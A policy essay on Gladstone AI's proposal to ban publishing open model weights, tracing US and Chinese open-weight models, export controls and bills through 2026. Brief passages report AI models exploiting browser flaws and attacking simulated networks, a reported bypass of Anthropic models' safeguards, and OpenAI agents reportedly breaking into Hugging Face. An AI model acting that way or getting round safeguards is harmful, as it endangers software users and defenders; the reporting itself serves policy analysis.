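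Jeremie Harris also co-hosts the weekly news podcast Last Week in AI. In August 2025, he and Andrey Kurenkov recorded the episode *GPT 5, Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Open Source, Astrocade* (2025), a few days after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the kind of release the 2024 plan was meant to control. The title uses "open source" for an open-weight model, the same loose wording that had made Gladstone's proposal sound broader than it was. There is no record of either brother or Beall publicly withdrawing the recommendation, or campaigning for it after 2024.

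## Whether a US ban could stop the spread

Gregory Allen, the CSIS analyst who doubted that the United States would outlaw large training runs, also questioned whether a ban on open weights would work. He told TIME he sympathized with the worry behind the proposal, because open models make it harder for policymakers to manage the risks. But he pointed out that an American ban would not bind developers in other countries, and wondered whether open-source work would move to Europe.

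Some leading open developers were already outside the United States, including Mistral in France and the Abu Dhabi institute behind Falcon 180B. In July 2024, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 a day after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and reported an MMLU score of 84.0%, about a point below Meta's. Mowshowitz expected the example thresholds to drive AI development overseas, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China.

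### Gladstone's answer

Harris and colleagues wanted domestic rules first, then international ones. In Mowshowitz's summary of their fifth line of effort, the US government would first state an official position on catastrophic AI risk. Its diplomats would brief foreign leaders, and its ambassador to the United Nations would start work on an intergovernmental commission. A treaty would then extend the licensing rules to other countries and make cloud providers report to the authorities. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the supply of advanced chips.

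If the US ban came before the treaty, American developers could face restrictions years before anyone else did. Foreign developers could keep publishing model weights until the treaty took effect, and nobody could recall the weights already released.

Mowshowitz thought a treaty was the right goal but asked why China would sign one. He read the supply-chain proposals as reserving AI for America and its friends. He thought a workable plan would either offer China something it wanted or explain how the controls could succeed without China, and he found neither. He added that strict compute limits made the second option harder, because a country that has stopped training larger models can't count on staying far enough ahead of China to ignore its choices. Gladstone listed reliable verification as an unsolved problem.

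China has since gained more reasons to refuse. Two days after the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the city government promoted it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). A city's publicity is weak evidence of what national leaders would accept in a treaty, but officials who are proud of these models would presumably want a lot in return for stopping their release.

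### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had previewed its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up with closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on them, puts R1's price at a thirtieth of o1's.

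Other Chinese releases followed. Epoch combines a model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and estimates the model's training compute where it can. The table also includes two closed OpenAI models for comparison.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (base) | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
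| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | No estimate | 151.6 |

All four open models with a compute estimate fall in Gladstone's Tier 3, so the example rules would have barred an American company from publishing them. Each used far less compute than GPT-4 but scored well above it, as expected when training methods keep improving.

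Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token (NVIDIA, *Kimi-K3*). By the usual formula, training it on more than about 16 trillion tokens would take over 10^25 FLOP, the level at which Gladstone's example forbids training altogether. DeepSeek used nearly that many tokens for V3 in 2024, so K3 probably exceeded that level. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot also claims K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, which presumably means that it gets more ability out of the same compute.

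These later models are also more useful than R1 was. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But it finds that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the programming and multi-step tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills shortly before Moonshot published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at such work until then. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most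 serious result, whereas the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and its designers had made sure the attack could be completed.

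### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model, found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and averaged the delays. The average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch had found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models were not steadily catching up.

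The true gap may well be wider. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

CAISI (2026) found a longer lag when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the difficulty of the problems the model solved. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 was about two months behind the American frontier, but CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because DeepSeek picked the tests it reported, while CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two that outsiders could not easily train for. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that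 this June 2026 model matched a closed model from six months earlier overall, and one from four months earlier on cyber tasks.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. On simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

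UK AISI trusts the network results less because it has only a few networks, and it says it probably underestimated the open models slightly by not tuning its setup for them. GLM-5.2 had also matched only models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had recorded. Open models might take longer to match those jumps. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, led by GLM-5.3, were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

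The estimates range from four to eight months, depending on the test and the model. An American ban could therefore keep a new ability out of public hands for a few months, but after that a foreign company would probably publish a model with the same ability.

### Would a ban have delayed foreign developers?

A ban could have slowed foreign developers only if they depended on American weights. Mowshowitz claimed in March 2024 that China got almost all its AI abilities from the United States, through spying, training on the output of American models, and using open releases. This was partly true. DeepSeek's first large language model and the Yi models from 01.AI, another Chinese company, closely followed the design of Meta's Llama.

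But both companies copied a design and trained their own weights from scratch. They could have learned most of the design from Meta's research papers, which a ban on publishing weights would not cover. Chinese developers soon had domestic models to learn from as well. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3.

Foreign developers may still depend on American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Moonshot's K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work. If so, Moonshot has been learning from closed models, and a ban on open weights would not stop it, because distillation requires only the answers that any customer can get.

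By August 2025, a ban on American releases would barely have changed which models people could download. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released that month, scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, while a version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released eleven days earlier scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that gpt-oss gave people a new ability. A ban in 2023, when Llama was the model that most others copied, might have delayed foreign developers by some months, but Gladstone didn't propose one until 2024.

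### Which models people would use instead

A ban would have more effect on where people get their models. A hospital or bank that can't send its data to an outside company would have to choose between a small American model, which might still be legal, and a much stronger Chinese one.

Many users are already moving to Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that businesses are increasingly questioning what they pay Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese models can be much cheaper. One long UK AISI run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both of which are Chinese.

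Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing open models, used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The shift could also make misuse slightly easier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. This difference is of limited importance, since anyone with the weights of an American model could remove its refusals. Washington's greater worry is that foreign companies would decide what goes into the models that American businesses build on. It is unclear how many users would switch, because some would accept a closed American service instead.

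### What chip controls can reach

Chip controls can affect a developer in Hangzhou in a way that an American publishing ban cannot, because the United States and its allies control key parts of the chip supply chain. Harris and colleagues thought regulating the spread of this hardware might be the "most important requirement to safeguard long-term global safety and security from AI". TIME reports that they wanted the government to explore granting export licences only for chips that could reveal whether someone was using them in a large training run.

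The compute figures are consistent with a real constraint on Chinese developers. Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and xAI's Grok 4 about 86 times as much. But smaller budgets or better methods could also explain much of the difference. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, so even if the controls limited the size of Chinese training runs, they did not stop Chinese developers from soon reaching nearly the same ability.

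To stop a model like K2.5, an export rule would have to account for nearly every large chip shipment, including chips that a Chinese company rents in another country. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, about 1,900 H100s could complete K2.5's training in three months. Moonshot would have needed more for experiments, but still only a tiny share of the world's supply. The number of chips needed for a model of the same ability keeps falling.

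Chip controls, unlike a publishing ban, can also limit who runs a model after its release. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 35 H100s. Those chips would have cost about a million dollars at 2024 prices. Compression would reduce the number needed, and a criminal could rent the machines by the hour, so the hardware requirement hinders large-scale use more than it prevents use altogether.

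Gladstone AI warned that too much regulation might undermine its policy by strengthening foreign chip makers and weakening America's hold on the supply chain. For a similar reason, it did not propose more intrusive monitoring. Chip controls are the better tool for slowing the largest foreign training runs, but neither they nor a publishing ban would likely have prevented the open models of 2025 and 2026.

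### Sharing models or buying time

Ben Brooks, who criticised the plan in 2024 while at Stability AI, has argued that the United States would harm itself by restricting the kinds of models that China shares. Events since the release of R1 make this a strong argument. Developers build tools around the models they can download, and students learn on them. If the best downloadable models are all Chinese, American companies lose the influence that comes from this use, and the dangerous abilities spread anyway.

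Harris and colleagues tried to answer the general worry about competitiveness in section 0.4.2 of their plan. According to Mowshowitz, they said that the rules would not affect most American AI work, and that some loss of speed was necessary to avoid imposing catastrophic risks on everyone else. They also argued that better security would help American companies by making it harder for rivals to steal their work. That last argument works for companies that sell access to a closed model, but not for American developers competing for customers who want the weights.

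The case for a ban depends on how useful a lag of a few months is. UK AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders had a real advantage in July 2026, when the best closed models could take over a target through about half of the browser flaws in the institutes' test and K3 could not do so through any of them.

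An American company could end that advantage in a day by publishing the weights of a frontier model. Meta, long the leading American publisher of open weights, came fairly close to having such a model with Muse Spark, released in April 2026. It scores 155.1 on Epoch's index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, which came out the same month. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, though no law required it to. As long as the leading companies see a commercial reason to keep their weights private, a ban would mostly guard against one of them changing its mind.

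How much a delay helps also depends on how well defenders use it. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open model several months behind the frontier, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the updates and were still vulnerable.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do. A browser maker that can search its own code with a closed model may need only a few months to fix the flaws it finds, but a hospital that takes years to replace its software would still be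 exposed when a comparable open model was released.

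## What US policy did instead

The State Department distanced itself from the plan it had paid for. It called Gladstone AI's work one source among many and told The Washington Times in June 2024 that people in the AI community disagreed about how serious and urgent the risk was. The statement did not mention open weights.

There is no public evidence that the plan influenced any later federal decision. Some later measures resemble parts of it, but officials had many other advisers and, by 2026, much more powerful models to worry about.

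Gladstone asked officials to consider banning the publication of model weights. The government has since used export controls and argued about Chinese models, but it has not outlawed publication. News reports often confuse several measures that would have very different effects. A ban on publishing weights would stop an American company from posting its own model, while a ban on using foreign weights would stop it from running a model that a developer in Beijing had posted. An export control on closed weights limits who can receive a model that its developer already keeps private.

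### NTIA asks for evidence first

NTIA published its advice on open-weight models in July 2024, four months after Gladstone's plan came out. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting weights, but also too little evidence to rule out future restrictions. It opposed an early ban partly because regulators and researchers learn about the risks and benefits of open models by studying released ones.

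The agency wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the evidence justified it. If officials worried that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, for example, they would choose warning signs, such as the results of laboratory trials or the availability of certain materials. They would then set a threshold for each sign and list possible responses in advance. If the evidence crossed a threshold, they would consider intervening. They could restrict the weights only if they found that the added risk of open release substantially outweighed the added benefit.

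Open models tend to reach the same abilities as closed models some months later, so closed models would provide the early warning. NTIA therefore wanted the most capable closed models to be audited, and wanted the audits to be compulsory where the law allowed. It called the delay the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best during that period, before the ability appears in an open model.

Gladstone's licensing scheme differs from this approach at almost every step:

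| Step | Gladstone's plan | NTIA's report |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Developers above a threshold need a licence | Developers may publish |
| Who must produce the evidence | The developer | The government |
| What they must show | The model is safe | Added risk substantially outweighs added benefit |
| What triggers a restriction | Training compute or a test score | Warning signs for a particular risk |
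| If the evidence is unclear | The weights stay private | The developer can publish the weights |
| Cost of a mistake | The public loses a harmless model | Nobody can recall a dangerous one |

The two approaches share many tools. NTIA's list of possible responses includes licences before release, a rule that developers may offer a model only through their own servers, and a complete ban on distributing it. But NTIA wrote that such measures "should require significant evidence of risk", while Gladstone proposed in its guide for Congress that developers show "with high confidence" that a model would be safe before they built it. Nobody could measure the danger of open models well in 2024, and in such cases the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

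NTIA accepted training compute as a first filter but warned that any fixed limit could go out of date. President Biden's executive order had defined the models of concern partly as having at least tens of billions of weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet that definition, yet it beat Llama 2 70B on several tests. Some tools for designing biological molecules are even smaller, with only a few hundred million weights. The agency thought that controls on physical materials might work better than controls on models for some risks.

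The evidence available in 2024 fits NTIA's position better than Gladstone's, but the agency's procedure only works if the government can act quickly. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It put off setting thresholds and did not examine in detail which laws would authorise a restriction. By 2026 open models were about four to eight months behind closed ones. If officials had to agree on a threshold and then ask Congress for the power to act, they would probably be too late.

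### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and certain closed model weights but not open weights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the chips and closed weights away from anyone who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. The controls on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order.

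The rule did not restrict open-weight models, and American export law generally exempts technology that its owner has published. A company might therefore need a licence to copy its weights to one data centre abroad, but not to post them for the whole world. This makes sense if the government wants to protect secrets, since published weights are no longer secret, but much less sense if it wants to stop proliferation, which was Gladstone's concern.

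Industry criticized the rule immediately. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, said it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

The document that rescinded the rule also tightened the controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence if they have reason to know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the 40% efficiency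 assumed earlier, that many chips could do the computation estimated for training Kimi K2.5 in seven or eight months, so the limit would slow such a run more than prevent it.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. The administration called the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" in the text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It also saw strategic value in open models, which could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and it wanted those standards to be American.

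Most of the measures in this part of the plan would make computing power easier to get. A start-up that needs a large cluster often has to sign a long contract with a big cloud company, and few start-ups can afford one. The administration proposed a market in which buyers could pay for computing power as they needed it or reserve it in advance, as they do with commodities. It also wanted technology companies to give academics more access to their models and computers. The plan gave NTIA, which a year earlier had studied when to restrict open weights, the job of helping small businesses adopt open-weight models.

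The plan's passage on open models does not set a level of danger at which the government would overrule a developer's decision to release a model. NTIA had kept that option, so the administration had moved even further from Gladstone's position. But the plan is policy rather than law, so the administration could change it without Congress.

### Switching off Fable and Mythos

Less than a year later, the same administration forced two of the most capable closed models off the market. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* cites public reports that another American company had alerted officials to a way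 around the models' safeguards. Users could reportedly get the models to find unknown security flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government did not publish the order or the exemption in the Federal Register, its official journal.

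The order had nothing to do with publishing weights, since Anthropic had kept them private. It most resembles the emergency powers in Gladstone's plan, which would let officials stop a model after an unexpected discovery. But Gladstone wanted Congress to create those powers and give companies a right to sue for their losses. Lutnick instead relied on existing export law and treated access to a model as an export. Mondaq calls this interpretation novel, and courts might not accept it.

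The episode supports Gladstone's argument that control over the weights matters in an emergency. Officials heard about a weakness after the release, and Anthropic could still switch the models off because it had kept the weights.

It also showed how such a power can push customers away. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that if America could "turn off the switch" overnight, that would damage its own AI companies and the economies that depend on them. A foreign business that lost access for three weeks has a good reason to prefer a model it can download, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

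The Commerce Department might try the same method against an open release. NTIA had named export law as one possible basis for restricting weights, and if letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export, publishing the weights for everyone would seem to count too. A letter sent before the release would in effect ban publishing that model. The company could reply that export law exempts published technology, and a court would have to decide whether the exemption covers weights that are not yet public. Nobody has reported such a letter.

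### The dispute over Chinese models

Officials had meanwhile been discussing limits on Chinese open-weight models for about a year. An Axios report of 20 July 2026, as summarised by the marketing news site PPC Land, described several attempts. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled technology without a licence. It also drafted rules under laws that protect domestic supply chains. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who feared harming innovation stopped all these efforts.

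Moonshot's Kimi K3 and White House staff changes then strengthened the supporters of restrictions. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, a source told Axios that the government was now doing something "slower and more durable" than a ban. It could use purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure to make companies avoid Chinese models. But Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which an interagency panel had approved, to avoid friction with Beijing.

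A ban on using Chinese models would do little about the danger that worried Gladstone. American businesses would have to stop using the weights, but the files would stay online for everyone else, including criminals. The ban might protect those businesses from hidden backdoors or dependence on a Chinese supplier. It would also protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from cheaper competitors, which The Decoder suggests may be part of the motive.

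Nvidia organised the industry's joint letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Seventy-seven organisations eventually signed it, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed that they were missing, according to *open weights*, Techdirt's collection of articles on the subject.

The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common and mostly legitimate technique, and wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws. Fortune points out that many signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and the president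 of Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, said he would welcome the pressure on prices. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence about safety, although the signatories' interests do not make their arguments wrong.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July for Anthropic, which had neither signed the letter nor released an open-weight model. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," and he considered models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that a ban on Chinese models would miss the people most likely to misuse them, who are rarely legitimate American businesses. He preferred chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

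Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a strong enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case.

His statement is compatible with keeping some weights private. A compulsory test is useful only if models can fail it, and open models would fail more often if the testers assumed, as they should, that someone would remove the safeguards. Mike Masnick made this complaint more harshly in Techdirt, with a headline saying that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. That overstates Amodei's position, because he wanted the tests to establish whether openness adds risk. Even so, Amodei's proposal is closer to Gladstone's licensing scheme than a ban on Chinese models would be, since his proposal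 and Gladstone's would both check a model before its developer could release it.

According to PPC Land's summary, another of Axios's sources said that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. The summary does not name the labs, so the claim neither supports nor contradicts Amodei's denial.

In August the administration was working out the voluntary review that the 2026 executive order had set up. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would not have to take part, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specifies that the exemption covers open-weight models made by American companies. If so, officials would examine closed models, which a company can still withdraw after release, but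 not American open models, which it can't. This is defensible as long as American open models trail the closed ones, because testing a closed model gives warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. It would be very hard to defend if an American company published the weights of a frontier model.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

On 18 November, Reuters reported that Trump administration officials were considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI (in an article carried by NDTV as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*). Airbnb, for example, would have to say that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. It was unclear whether the disclosure idea had much support, and officials had still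 not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

Congress was also more interested in competing with Chinese open models than in stopping American ones. In September it advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, went further. It proposed that AI labs that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule should get some protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

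China may limit its own exports of AI. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls that cover some AI models, and required companies to register certain exports in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft doesn't make clear what counts as exporting a model. If China did restrict the publication of weights, the most practical objection to an American ban, that Chinese models would quickly fill the gap, would be weaker.

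The federal proposal closest to Gladstone's was a bill that three senators were negotiating in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. If the bill covered open models, officials could use it to stop a developer from publishing weights, but only after judging the particular model unsafe, whereas Gladstone's example tiers would have ruled out publication based on compute or a test score alone.

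Anthropic's draft bill would put a heavier burden on the government. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that the model would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The bill is far closer to NTIA's approach than to Gladstone's. For an open model, the department would need to persuade the judge before the release, when the evidence is weakest.

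Involving a judge would also help such a law survive a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech.

The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, relies on disclosure. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), developers of the largest models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. The bill would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

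California came closer than Congress to restricting publication. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban could have covered publishing weights, and developers of open models were among the bill's strongest opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

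In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that would meet in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner. Her reported changes would keep stricter state laws in force and require more disclosure when developers use AI to build new models, but none concerns the publication of weights. At the start of December, lawmakers from both parties were also trying to use the annual defence bill to tighten limits on chip exports, with support from both parties' House leaders.
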